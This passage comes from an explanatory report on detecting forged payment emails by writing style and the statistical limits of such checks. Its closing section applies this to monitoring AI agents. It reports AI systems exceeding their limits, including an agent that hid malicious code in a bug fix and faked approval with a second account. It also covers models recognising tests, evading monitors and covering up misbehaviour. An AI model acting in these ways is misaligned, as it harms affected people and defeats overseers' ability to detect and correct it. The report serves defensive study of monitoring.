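Light editing may leave a different trace. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that text written by a model had a more varied vocabulary and higher entropy than human writing. Text that a model had only edited showed a small rise in variety and a fall in entropy. Style features separated edited text from generated text, but were much less effective at separating edited text from human writing.

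A defender might therefore distinguish an email that Dana typed and had a model polish from a forgery that a model wrote entirely. But this fails when Dana sends a draft that a model wrote entirely, or when an attacker types a rough message and asks a model to polish it.

### Editing a draft to sound like oneself

If people put their own style back into a draft before sending it, a sender profile might still work. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested whether people can do this, in the experiment whose letters and wedding vows Maier and colleagues later reused. Each of the 81 participants chose six writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them and listed details to include. They wrote two alone, and for the other four they edited a draft by o4-mini until it sounded like them.

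The researchers used LUAR to compare the texts and asked participants how well each text captured their style. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the person's unassisted writing, after editing compared with before | 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.71 |
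| Similarity to model-written text, after editing compared with before | −0.41 | −0.44 to −0.39 |
| Edited draft's similarity to the person's unassisted writing, compared with its similarity to model-written text | −1.43 | −1.55 to −1.32 |
| Edited draft's similarity to other people's edited drafts, compared with its similarity to the person's unassisted writing | 1.14 | 1.02 to 1.26 |
| How well the edited draft captured the person's style in their own opinion, compared with their unassisted writing | 0.01 | −0.17 to 0.19 |

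Editing moved the drafts more towards the participants' own styles than towards other people's, so participants weren't just making the text sound generally human. But the edited drafts stayed much closer to the model's writing than to the participants' own. The participants didn't seem to notice this: they felt the edited drafts represented them as well as the texts they had written alone, and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with LUAR's measurements.

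Participants removed mostly the well-known signs of machine writing, and not all of those. They cut 23% of the drafts' 254 em dashes and used five times as many contractions, but they usually kept words such as "exploring" and "guiding", which were common in the drafts and almost absent from their unassisted writing.

Mistakes carried a lot of personal style. One participant added two lines containing the typo "anotjer" and two commas with no space after them, a habit also found in their unassisted writing. The addition raised the text's similarity to the participant's own style from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the errors, the similarity fell to 0.70. An assistant that tidies Dana's emails would remove this kind of evidence.

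Results for wedding vows may not apply to work email, because people probably spend less effort on a payment reminder. In an exploratory analysis, participants removed only about half as much of the model's style when they rated personal style as less important. On the other hand, the unassisted texts were written for different tasks from the edited ones, which may have made participants seem less like themselves than they were. LUAR may also measure things that people don't consider part of their style.

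In a trial with 100 people described in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), however, those who relied heavily on a model to write an essay felt that it no longer kept to their own voice. The results may differ because Baumler and colleagues had everyone work on the draft, which could make it feel like their own. Either way, a company can't rely on Dana to know which of her emails will look unlike her.

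In Maier and colleagues' reanalysis, newer models given one sample of a person's writing came closer to that person's style than the person's own editing had. An assistant that learns from Dana's sent folder could therefore reduce false alarms, but it would be just as useful to someone who had broken into her account.

### Test collections from before language models

The false alarm rates for IdentityMailer, LambdaG and Dube's network all come from Enron mail. Enron collapsed in 2001, about two decades before chatbots could draft emails for its employees. Gascon and colleagues' collection and Trend Micro's trial are more recent but date from 2018 or earlier. Malik and Awan deliberately chose older collections because they needed original texts that no language model had written or edited.

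Later studies by Zeng and Nini and by Wang and colleagues used modern language models to create forgeries, but their genuine messages still came from the old Enron emails. In these experiments, a difference between modern machine writing and email typed in 2001 can look like a difference between an impostor and the real sender. Detectors may therefore be worse at catching forgeries than reported when the genuine sender also uses a model.

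Published false alarm rates are probably too low for people who use assistants heavily, but may still be about right for people who write everything themselves. A company that wants to know its own rates should run the check on recent mail and report results for the two groups separately. An average over all staff could look acceptable while the check flags a few heavy users several times a day.

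### When the attacker uses the victim's assistant

Attackers who have broken into a mailbox may not need their own language model. Barracuda, the security company behind BEC-Guard, describes a controlled demonstration with Microsoft's Copilot in *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026). Its testers started with one employee's compromised account and used Copilot to write to the chief executive in that employee's style. The email led to the takeover of the chief executive's account too.

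From there the assistant found a pending payment of $247,500 and drafted a request in the chief executive's style for the finance team to change the recipient's bank details. In the demonstration, the finance team made the change and the money went to an account the testers controlled. The request came from the real mailbox, passed authentication and named a real transaction.

Barracuda, which sells protection against such attacks, did not measure how closely the emails matched the chief executive's style or run a style check on them. The demonstration shows that the attack is feasible, but not how often it would work. Barracuda argues that the main danger is speed, because the assistant gives the attacker no access that the stolen account didn't already provide.

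The hardest case for a style check is when Dana and the attacker both ask her assistant to write a payment request, because both emails then come from the same model and draw on the same sent folder. Style can still distinguish the emails if Dana edits her drafts in a way the attacker doesn't, or if she seldom uses the assistant.

In the earlier example with one measurement, suppose the attacker's emails average 5, with the same spread as Dana's assisted mail. The typed-only profile would flag almost all of them, but also 24% of her genuine mail, for a likelihood ratio of about 4. The ratio is above 1 only because Dana uses the assistant for just one email in five. If she used it for every email, the check would flag her mail and the forgeries at the same rate, and the ratio would be 1 whatever the profile.

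### Separate profiles

A company could give Dana one profile for typed mail and another for assisted mail, much as Stringhini and Thonnard suggested for executives whose assistants write from the same account. In the example, the two profiles would accept scores from −2 to 2 and from 3 to 7. The check would then flag only 4.4% of Dana's genuine mail, and it would no longer accept scores between 2 and 3, which fall between her two styles.

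But it would also flag only 4.4% of forgeries written with her assistant, so a flag would not help identify them. The second profile, built from Dana's assisted mail, might also accept much of her colleagues' assisted mail. Rewriting made different people's texts more alike in Malik and Awan's experiment, and the edited drafts in the letter-writing experiment resembled each other more than they resembled their authors' unassisted writing. An attacker could also aim for whichever of Dana's two profiles was easier to match.

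### Retraining

Dana's style will also drift as she uses the assistant more and as its developer updates the model. Retraining her profile often keeps it current and reduces false alarms. However, if her emails become more like the assistant's default style, the updated profile will too, and anyone with a similar assistant can match it more easily.

Retraining can also absorb an attacker's mail. Suppose the software keeps a running average of Dana's style and accepts any message within a distance $r$ of it. An attacker in her account sends a share $q$ of its messages, each as far from the average as the check allows and always in the same direction. Dana's own mail pulls the average back. The two effects balance when the average has moved by

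$$s=\frac{q}{1-q}\,r$$

If one message in ten is the attacker's, the average moves by only $0.11r$. If the attacker sends as many messages as Dana does, the average moves by $r$, and the check will accept a forgery twice as far from her real style as before. A single fraudulent request would hardly affect a profile like this, but a patient attacker could send harmless messages first to shift it.

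Such a flood of mail might itself raise an alarm, but other profiles could be easier to shift. IdentityMailer and EmailProfiler both use a support vector machine, which sets its boundary mainly from the examples closest to that boundary, so a few carefully chosen messages might shift it more than they would shift an average.

The company could wait a month before adding new mail to the profile, which would leave time to remove an attacker's messages if someone discovers the break-in. It could also keep an older copy of the profile, compare the two, and investigate any sudden change. Waiting makes the profile less current, so Dana's own mail would trigger more false alarms after she starts using an assistant or switches to a new one. Waiting also doesn't help if the attacker goes unnoticed for longer than the delay.

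### Logging which messages were assisted

With separate profiles, the software has to determine which one applies. Guessing from the text is unreliable, and Dana may not remember or notice how much of a draft she kept after editing. The mail program could instead record when its assistant drafts or rewrites a message.

A log of requests to Dana's assistant would make the two profiles harder to exploit. If an attacker wrote the forgery with an outside chatbot and pasted it in, the log would contain no request for that email, and the software would apply the stricter profile for typed mail. If the attacker used her assistant, the email might pass the style check, but the log would contain a request that Dana never made, with its time and session. The company would need to store the log outside her account, because an intruder may delete traces from the mailbox, as Barracuda's testers did.

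Honest use of outside tools would cause false alarms, since Dana may also paste in text from a chatbot on her phone. The company could reduce these by providing an assistant that people want to use, or by recording when someone pastes a long passage into an email.

If Tom saw a "written with AI" label on Dana's messages, she might worry about her credibility and move to a tool that leaves no label, and the log would lose its value. *Should AI write your work emails?*, from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, describes a survey of 1,100 professionals by University of Southern California researchers, who warn that AI-assisted emails can damage managers' credibility. The label would also tell Tom little, because a forgery from Dana's own assistant would carry it too.

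## Statistical limits on detection and imitation

If Dana and an attacker both have her assistant write every email, their messages may be so alike that no style check can separate them. More often, the two kinds of mail overlap only partly in style, and the size of the overlap limits how well any possible style check can tell them apart.

### Measuring the overlap

Think of each message as a random draw. Dana's genuine emails come from a probability distribution $G$, which gives the probability of every message she might send. The attacker's forgeries come from another distribution, $F$. The total variation distance (TV) between the two is half the sum of their differences over all possible messages $x$:

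$$\text{TV}=\frac12\sum_x|F(x)-G(x)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no message could come from both. The example below uses invented figures and covers only how an email opens.

| Opening | Dana's emails | Forgeries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi" | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| "Hello" | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| No greeting | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

The differences in greeting frequency add up to 60 percentage points, and the total variation distance (TV) is half that, or 0.3. A check that flags every email without "Hi" catches 60% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 30% of Dana's mail. The gap between those rates is also 0.3, and no rule based only on the greeting can achieve a larger one.

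The same is true of complete messages. If a check flags a set of messages $S$, its detection rate is $F(S)$ and its false alarm rate is $G(S)$. The gap is widest when $S$ contains exactly the messages that are more probable as forgeries than as Dana's own mail, and it then equals TV. For every other check the gap is the same or smaller, so

$$\text{detection rate}\le\text{false alarm rate}+\text{TV}$$

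If the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and forged messages is 0.5, no detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% can catch more than 50.1% of forgeries. A better algorithm can't raise that ceiling, because it depends on how much the two kinds of message overlap. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) makes this point about machine-text detectors and adds that perfect detection requires a TV of 1, which means the two sources can never produce the same text. The 29-word message Tom received doesn't meet that condition, since Dana could easily have written it.

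Most checks will fall well short of the 50.1% ceiling. Suppose a check gives each message a suspicion score, and the scores of genuine and forged mail follow bell curves of equal width. If the total variation distance between the curves is 0.5, their averages are 1.35 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 0.1% of Dana's genuine mail would then catch only about 4% of the forgeries. A check could get near 50.1% only if about half the forgeries contained something Dana almost never writes, such as "Dear Colleague".

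### The bound on the best possible detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this inequality into a limit on the AUC (they write AUROC), which here is the chance that a random forgery gets a higher suspicion score than a random genuine message. The AUC is also the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. At a false alarm rate of $x$, the detection rate can't exceed $x+\text{TV}$ or 1, whichever is smaller. Adding up the area gives

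$$\text{AUC}\le\int_0^1\min(x+\text{TV},\,1)\,dx=\frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

For a TV of 0.5 the limit is 0.875. The best check in the bell-curve example reaches 0.83.

The proof works for any two distributions. Sadasivan and colleagues mention the case where one is a single person's writing and the other comes from a model trained to mimic particular people, so the proof covers Dana and her impersonator. But the formula only limits how well any detector can perform at a given total variation distance (TV). It doesn't measure how close current models come to anyone's style.

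Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to get harder because they assume more advanced models will have a smaller TV from human writing. Their evidence from real text covers only four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. There are too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each, so they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. The estimated TV fell as the models got larger. However, sorting words into five groups discards most of what makes a style personal, and GPT-2 wasn't imitating an individual. The imitation tests on reviews and letters are more relevant to Dana, although each uses a particular verifier to measure the gap instead of estimating TV.

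Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV, so a verifier's results can show that TV is large but not that it is small. The check in the earlier worked example caught 95% of forgeries and flagged 3.2% of genuine mail, so TV was at least 0.918. If another check misses most forgeries, TV may be small, or the check may fail to detect a clue, as LUAR did with Gemini's copied sentences.

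#### One limit for each sender

Garland studies universities, where the person marking an essay often doesn't know how that student usually writes. Suppose a university caps each student's false alarm rate at 1%, and the total variation (TV) distance between one student's writing and the model's output is only 0.05. A detector that applies the same test to every student can then catch at most 6% of machine-written essays, whoever submits them.

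A company that runs one machine-text detector on everyone's mail has the same problem. To protect an employee who naturally writes like a chatbot, it has to accept poor detection for all staff. With separate sender profiles, the 6% limit would apply only to forgeries in that employee's name. Garland also recommends building profiles of students' writing from several submissions.

Garland's detector and a style check lack different information. A university can generate as much machine text as it needs but may have no earlier writing by the student. Dana's firm has years of her mail but doesn't know which model or prompt an attacker will use. The ideal check flags messages that are more probable under $F$ than under $G$. A firm that doesn't know $F$ can't build this check and will usually do worse than the bound allows.

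### Pooling messages

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that Sadasivan and colleagues were too pessimistic, because a detector often has more than one text. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. Even if each post is only slightly more likely to come from a machine than from a person, the evidence accumulates across posts.

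Suppose an analyst has $n$ independent messages, either all genuine or all forged. The distance between the two kinds of *group* is then larger than the distance between single messages. One way to show this uses another measure of overlap:

$$B=\sum_x\sqrt{F(x)\,G(x)}$$

For $n$ independent messages, the overlap is $B^n$, because the probabilities multiply. $B$ is never larger than $\sqrt{1-\text{TV}^2}$, and one minus the group's distance, $\text{TV}_n$, is never larger than $B^n$. Combining these facts gives a bound that Chen and Kumagai (2017) prove in *Cutoffs for product chains*, a paper on random processes:

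$$\text{TV}_n\ge1-(1-\text{TV}^2)^{n/2}$$

With a TV of 0.5 and 20 messages, the right-hand side is $1-0.75^{10}$, or 0.94. Some check could therefore catch at least 94% of forged groups while flagging at most 6% of genuine ones. Chakraborty and colleagues' proof gives a weaker guarantee of 0.84 for the same case.

The number of messages needed grows roughly as $1/\text{TV}^2$. If good imitation cuts each message's TV from 0.5 to 0.1, the analyst needs about 570 messages for the same 0.94 guarantee.

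That guarantee covers the worst case, and the real benefit depends on how the forgeries differ from Dana's mail. The table compares two kinds of forgery that both have a TV of 0.1 for a single message.

| How the forgeries differ | TV for one message | TV for 20 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Every forgery is slightly off, and scores follow bell curves | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| One forgery in ten contains something Dana never writes, and the rest match her mail exactly | 0.1 | 0.88 |

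Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, shows that any estimate of the distance for $n$ pooled messages based only on the distances for single messages must, in the worst case, leave a gap between its upper and lower bounds that grows with $\sqrt n$. A firm that pools messages should therefore look for rare giveaways as well as average differences.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested pooling on news articles and Wikipedia passages. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. If the scores had followed bell curves, doubling the evidence would have raised the AUC only to about 0.81. The experiment probably overstates what a second message adds, because the single-passage classifier may have been far from the best possible, or the paired training data may have helped in some other way.

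Rivera Soto and colleagues' results on pooled blog texts fit the theory better. Their detectors missed an attack in single texts but caught it in five texts together, so the attack must have left some difference that the detectors could barely measure in one text.

### When one email completes the fraud

Pooling helps Tom very little, because he has only one email, and it asks him to pay today. For that decision $n$ is 1, so the original limit applies. The money may be gone by the time Dana's account has sent 20 forgeries. In reply to Chakraborty and colleagues, Sadasivan and colleagues similarly object that a teacher can't reasonably ask a student to write several essays for one assignment.

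A check can pool some evidence within a single message, since Chakraborty and colleagues count sentences rather than whole documents. A longer email therefore provides more evidence, but the email to Tom has only three sentences and a sign-off.

Pooling is more useful when the fraud takes longer. An attacker may exchange emails with a supplier for weeks before mentioning a payment, or write to dozens of employees from one account. The firm could then combine the evidence in time to protect later victims.

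In a compromised account, however, the forgeries are mixed with genuine mail, because Dana is still using it. If a share $q$ of the messages are forged and the software doesn't know which, the TV between a random message from the account and Dana's normal mail is $q$ times the TV between a forgery and her normal mail. With one forgery in 20 messages on average, a TV of 0.5 shrinks to 0.025. Even a pool of 20 such messages has a TV of at most 0.40, so it is less informative than the forged email would be alone.

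*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives a similar result for long texts that are partly human-like. In its lower bound, a half human-like text needs to be about four times as long for the same guarantee. The firm should therefore pool messages that share something else, such as a login session or an unusual request, instead of everything the account sent that week.

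#### Messages that share a cause

The calculations so far assume that the messages are independent. Emails from one attacker often aren't, because the same model and prompt may repeat the same mistakes. Dana's own emails from a day of hurried typing on her phone aren't independent either.

If the scores of any two messages have a correlation of $\rho$, whether the messages are genuine or forged, $n$ bell-curve scores carry as much information as

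$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 messages are worth about three. In the bell-curve example with a TV of 0.5 per message, pooling 20 independent messages raises TV above 0.99, but pooling 20 correlated ones raises it only to 0.76. Even an unlimited number of correlated messages would never raise it above 0.78.

Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to correlated text and conclude that detection remains possible for any TV above zero. Their formula requires more messages when the correlation is stronger or more of the messages are related, so collecting more related messages also raises the requirement. If the correlation is strong enough, the requirement grows as fast as the number of messages collected, and the formula no longer guarantees that any number will be enough.

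Correlation can also help the defender if it differs between genuine and forged emails. Twenty forgeries built from one template may each look plausible but resemble each other far more than Dana's emails do. An attacker can avoid this by varying the prompt.

### What each side has to work with

Neither Dana's firm nor the attacker knows her true distribution $G$, so both have to estimate it from a finite sample of her mail. An outsider may have only a few emails she sent to a client, which gives the firm an advantage. An attacker who has stolen her mailbox has the same sample as the firm, plus many emails from her colleagues, which help show which of her habits are unusual in the office.

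Having more of Dana's emails than the attacker has gives the firm only a limited advantage. Suppose Dana uses a semicolon in 5% of her emails. An attacker with 20 of them can estimate that rate only to within about five percentage points (one standard error), so might use a semicolon in 10% of forgeries. With 2,000 emails, the firm can estimate the rate to within about half a point. But a single suspicious email either contains a semicolon or doesn't, and the difference between 5% and 10% contributes a total variation distance (TV) of only 0.05. The firm knows Dana's habit precisely but has too little of the attacker's writing to compare with it.

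The attacker also doesn't need to match Dana's style exactly, because a check that flags only 0.1% of her genuine mail has to accept almost everything she writes, including her hurried and unusually formal messages. In the bell-curve example, 96% of forgeries pass even though the average forgery clearly differs from the average genuine email.

An attacker with a good copy of the check can generate several drafts and send one that passes. If the check catches 90% of drafts and drafts pass independently, the attacker needs ten on average. This selection changes the forgery distribution $F$, so a total variation distance (TV) measured on unselected imitations no longer describes the forgeries the defender receives.

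Research on source identification, the problem of deciding which source produced a sequence of data, treats the contest between attacker and defender as a game. In *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (2013), the attacker tries to pass off a sequence from one source as coming from another, and may alter it only up to a fixed limit. The attacker only needs to get the defender's score below a threshold, so the altered sequence doesn't have to match the imitated source exactly. The defender's best test doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy.

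*Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (2014) finds an equilibrium between attacker and defender for long sequences, but a short email contains much less data. The paper describes several versions of the game, which differ in how the two sides' samples are related. It also restricts the defender to counting how often each symbol occurs, whereas a real style check can use word order and grammar.

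A limit similar to the one on alterations applies to email fraud, because the attacker still has to make an unusual request, such as a payment to new bank details. In the earlier example, one in 2,000 genuine emails announces new bank details. If every forgery has to do so, a rule that flags every such announcement would catch all forgeries and 0.05% of genuine mail. The TV between complete messages is therefore at least 0.9995, even if the attacker copies Dana's style perfectly. The attacker could avoid the rule only by leaving the bank details unchanged, and then Tom's payment would go to Corvane.

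## What the email case implies for monitoring AI systems with other AI

Suppose Dana's firm gives part of Tom's job to an AI agent, a language model that can take actions as well as write. The agent compares invoices with orders, schedules payments and writes a short note about each payment. The firm could monitor the agent with a second program that learns what its output usually looks like and flags anything unusual, much as a style check does with Dana's mail. But the agent may be able to work out what the program treats as usual and keep its output within those limits, like an attacker who has read Dana's sent folder.

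A monitor could be looking for three different problems. The company that supplies the model might let a cheaper one answer some requests without telling the firm. The supplier might alter the model the firm chose, for example by retraining it. Or the expected model, unchanged, might take a harmful action, such as approving an invoice without checking it because the check was slow.

Style is direct evidence that a different model wrote the output, and sometimes that the expected model has been changed. It is much weaker evidence that the expected model is doing harm. The closest parallel in the email case is Dana herself defrauding the firm in emails that sound exactly like her.

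### Models have recognisable styles

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They then altered the responses to find out which features of the text distinguished the models.

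| What the classifier read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 97.1% |
| Responses translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Responses paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice provides most of the evidence for telling the models apart, but the translations show that their responses also differ in content. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each kind of altered text, so the figures measure how much evidence remains after the change. A classifier trained only on ordinary responses might do worse on paraphrases.

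In a test with four smaller open models, classifiers trained to identify which model wrote a response to one collection of prompts were right 88% to 99% of the time on the others. Sampling settings, which control how a model picks each word, had little effect on style. Classifiers trained to distinguish two settings of the same model were right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's style is therefore fairly stable in ordinary use, and probably more stable than Dana's.

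Newer models are recognisable too, though some more than others. In the product review experiment, Gupta and Ishihara's classifier often confused GPT 5.2 with GPT 5.2 Pro, and it did worst on Gemini 3 Pro, whose reviews it most often mistook for human ones.

Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 59.8% of the time on four sizes of the same Qwen model, where guessing gives 25%. Such a classifier also has to pick from a fixed list of models. When the researchers left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. A monitor needs a "none of these" option, which a style check has.

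Training can also carry a style from one model to another. When Sun and colleagues trained two models on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy at telling the models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They did not test whether either model could pass for ChatGPT. Still, a supplier who wanted to make a cheap model resemble an expensive one could start by training it on the expensive model's output.

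### Auditing a supplier

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests ways for a customer to find out whether a supplier has substituted a model. Asking the model its name is about as unreliable as trusting the display name on an email, because the supplier can add a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA". In the tests, this instruction made the answers much less reliable, although some models occasionally contradicted it.

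Style did not help distinguish quantised models, which store their parameters less precisely so that they cost less to run, from the originals. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four models from their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 responses from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance.

A supplier can also mix a few substituted answers with genuine ones. Suppose it answers 10% of requests with a substitute model, and the customer runs a classifier on 200 responses. The first two accuracies below are close to what Sun and colleagues measured for pairs of models, and the third is Cai and colleagues' result. The flag counts are calculated assuming that the classifier wrongly flags genuine responses at the same rate as it misses substituted ones.

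| Substitute | Accuracy on one response | Flags if the supplier is honest | Flags if 10% of answers are substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model from another company | 97% | 6 | 25 |
| A similar size from the same family | 63% | 74 | 79 |
| An 8-bit version of the same model | 50% | 100 | 100 |

The honest count typically varies by chance by about two flags in the first row and seven in the second. The customer would notice another company's model at once. For the sibling model, the gap would reach three standard deviations only after about 3,100 responses. This classifier couldn't detect the 8-bit version with any number of responses.

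Other tests compare whole collections of responses. Cai and colleagues tried one that measures how often two sets of answers have the same token in the same position. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version of a large model, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time. The researchers had set its false alarm rate at 5%, so a flag was no evidence of substitution.

Honest suppliers of the same model can also return different answers, so an auditor who treats every mismatch as fraud will accuse some of them. Cai and colleagues ran their own copies of two models, set to always choose the most probable token, and sent the same 100 queries to commercial services. In theory the answers should have been identical, but they never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

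*API-TAIL* (2026) uses a difference between honest variation and partial substitution. A legitimate change of settings, such as a new default system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), shifts all the responses together. A substitute that answers one request in ten produces a few responses that are individually odd. The test scores each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by how surprising it is under the claimed model at temperature $T$, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words:

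$$z_T(y)=\frac{-\log P_T(y\mid x)-\mu_T}{\sigma_T}$$

Here $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T$ are the mean and standard deviation of surprise for the claimed model's own responses at temperature $T$. The auditor looks for responses that score high at every temperature. *API-TAIL* reports that tests that had to allow for the same honest settings had no power to detect 10% substitution in 200 requests. Looking for high-scoring messages also suits a compromised account, where a few forgeries are mixed in with Dana's genuine emails.

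An alarm from such an audit doesn't show what kind of change took place. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) applies the same test to quantisation, fine-tuning, jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and full replacement, which would matter to a customer in very different ways. Fine-tuning, for example, might make a model safer or more dangerous, and the customer would have to test its behaviour to find out which.

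#### Evidence stronger than style

Some suppliers return log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues found that these can reveal even quantisation, but the customer needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison. In March 2025 OpenAI returned them for only the top 20 candidate tokens, and Anthropic returned none.

Secure hardware can instead certify which model is running, but only if the supplier agrees to use it. In Cai and colleagues' test, the hardware reduced tokens generated per second by 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once.

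This certificate resembles a DMARC pass because it would show that the approved model produced the payment agent's decision, but not that the decision was right. A laboratory that runs its own model can get similar assurance by comparing the stored parameters with an approved copy. Style audits are therefore most useful to outside customers, who can't inspect the machine running the model.

### Harm by the expected model

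In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that accompany Anthropic's general-release models.

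According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, the most serious case was an agent's attempt to plant malicious code in a public software project. The agent hid the code inside a legitimate bug fix and used a second account to fake approval for it. Like the forged email to Tom, the submission looked ordinary but had one harmful part. However, the agent did not need to imitate another model, so a check on which model was writing would not have flagged it.

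A baseline built from those 43 runs would include the misbehaviour. Harmful runs make up 21% of the total, so a monitor that flags only the most unusual 1% of such runs can catch at most 5% of the harmful ones, however well it measures unusualness. The 21% rate comes from one challenge with safeguards removed, so harmful runs are presumably much rarer in ordinary use. But the problem remains for any misbehaviour common enough to appear regularly in the baseline.

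Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the AISI incident and three earlier ones partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both traits in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. A monitor that has learned how such a model usually behaves may treat a new example of either trait as normal.

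The defender can judge an agent's actions instead of its writing style. In its June progress report, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its limits and how deceptive it was. An agent can do badly on both measures without changing its writing style. After the incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

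Dana's firm could add a similar rule for its payment agent. Whenever the agent tried to pay a new bank account, the software would hold the payment until someone had phoned the supplier, even if the agent's note sounded normal.

### Advantages the email defender lacks

The firm can run the agent on the same invoice as often as it likes, changing only the bank details, to see whether its decision changes. It can't ask Dana to write the same email a thousand times. The firm can also test the agent on invented frauds before giving it access to real money. These experiments are much better evidence than a comparison with past notes, because they show how the agent responds to a danger that may not have come up before.

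The results apply to real work only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A dishonest supplier can recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model, an attack that Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. A model that recognises a test may cause the same problem without the supplier's involvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The firm should therefore make its test invoices look like real ones and mix them with the agent's ordinary work.

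A laboratory can also record what happens inside the model, including its written reasoning and the activity of its neural network, while the firm can read only what Dana chose to send. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, says that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding what they do, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning traces and logs.

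This advantage depends on the agent being unable to alter the record. Rein recommends treating a model's reasoning and other output as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as critical to security. The firm had a similar problem, since an intruder in Dana's account could delete traces from the mailbox. A language model used as a monitor may also follow instructions hidden in the text it reads, a weakness that software that only counts commas doesn't have.

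Pooling evidence across outputs is also easier with a model, because one system may produce thousands of outputs a day. According to the blog commentary, Anthropic caught several attacks carried out through customers' compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests. But if the agent's first harmful act is an irreversible payment, the firm has no time to collect more evidence.

### A baseline that changes overnight

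Dana's style drifts over months, but an update, a new system prompt or a new kind of work can change the style of every copy of an AI agent on the same day. A monitor still using the old baseline may then flag everything the copies write.

The developer knows when it released an update and can generate thousands of new outputs to build another baseline the same day, whereas Dana's firm would have to wait for her to write more emails. But the new baseline may treat new misbehaviour as normal, much as a retrained profile of Dana could treat an attacker's emails as hers. Before accepting the new outputs as normal, the developer should check them against fixed rules about acceptable actions, not only against the previous version's outputs.

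A monitor from the same model family as the agent may understand the agent's work well, but similar training could also give the two similar blind spots. If both models learned to overlook a danger, the monitor may accept reasoning from the agent that ignores it. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the company used Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 to monitor internal use of its own models.

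Adding a second monitor helps less if both tend to miss the same cases. If each misses a share $m$ of harmful runs and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

Two monitors that each miss 20% of misbehaviour would together miss 4% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.5 they would miss 12%, and identical monitors would miss 20%. A laboratory could estimate the correlation by testing both monitors on the same examples of known misbehaviour. Using a model from another company might lower the correlation, though Sun and colleagues' results suggest that models trained on each other's output can become alike, at least in style.

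### Alarms and review load

False alarms and low base rates are problems in monitoring AI systems, just as they are in email. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and passed 9.2 million of them (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, and no others as severe.

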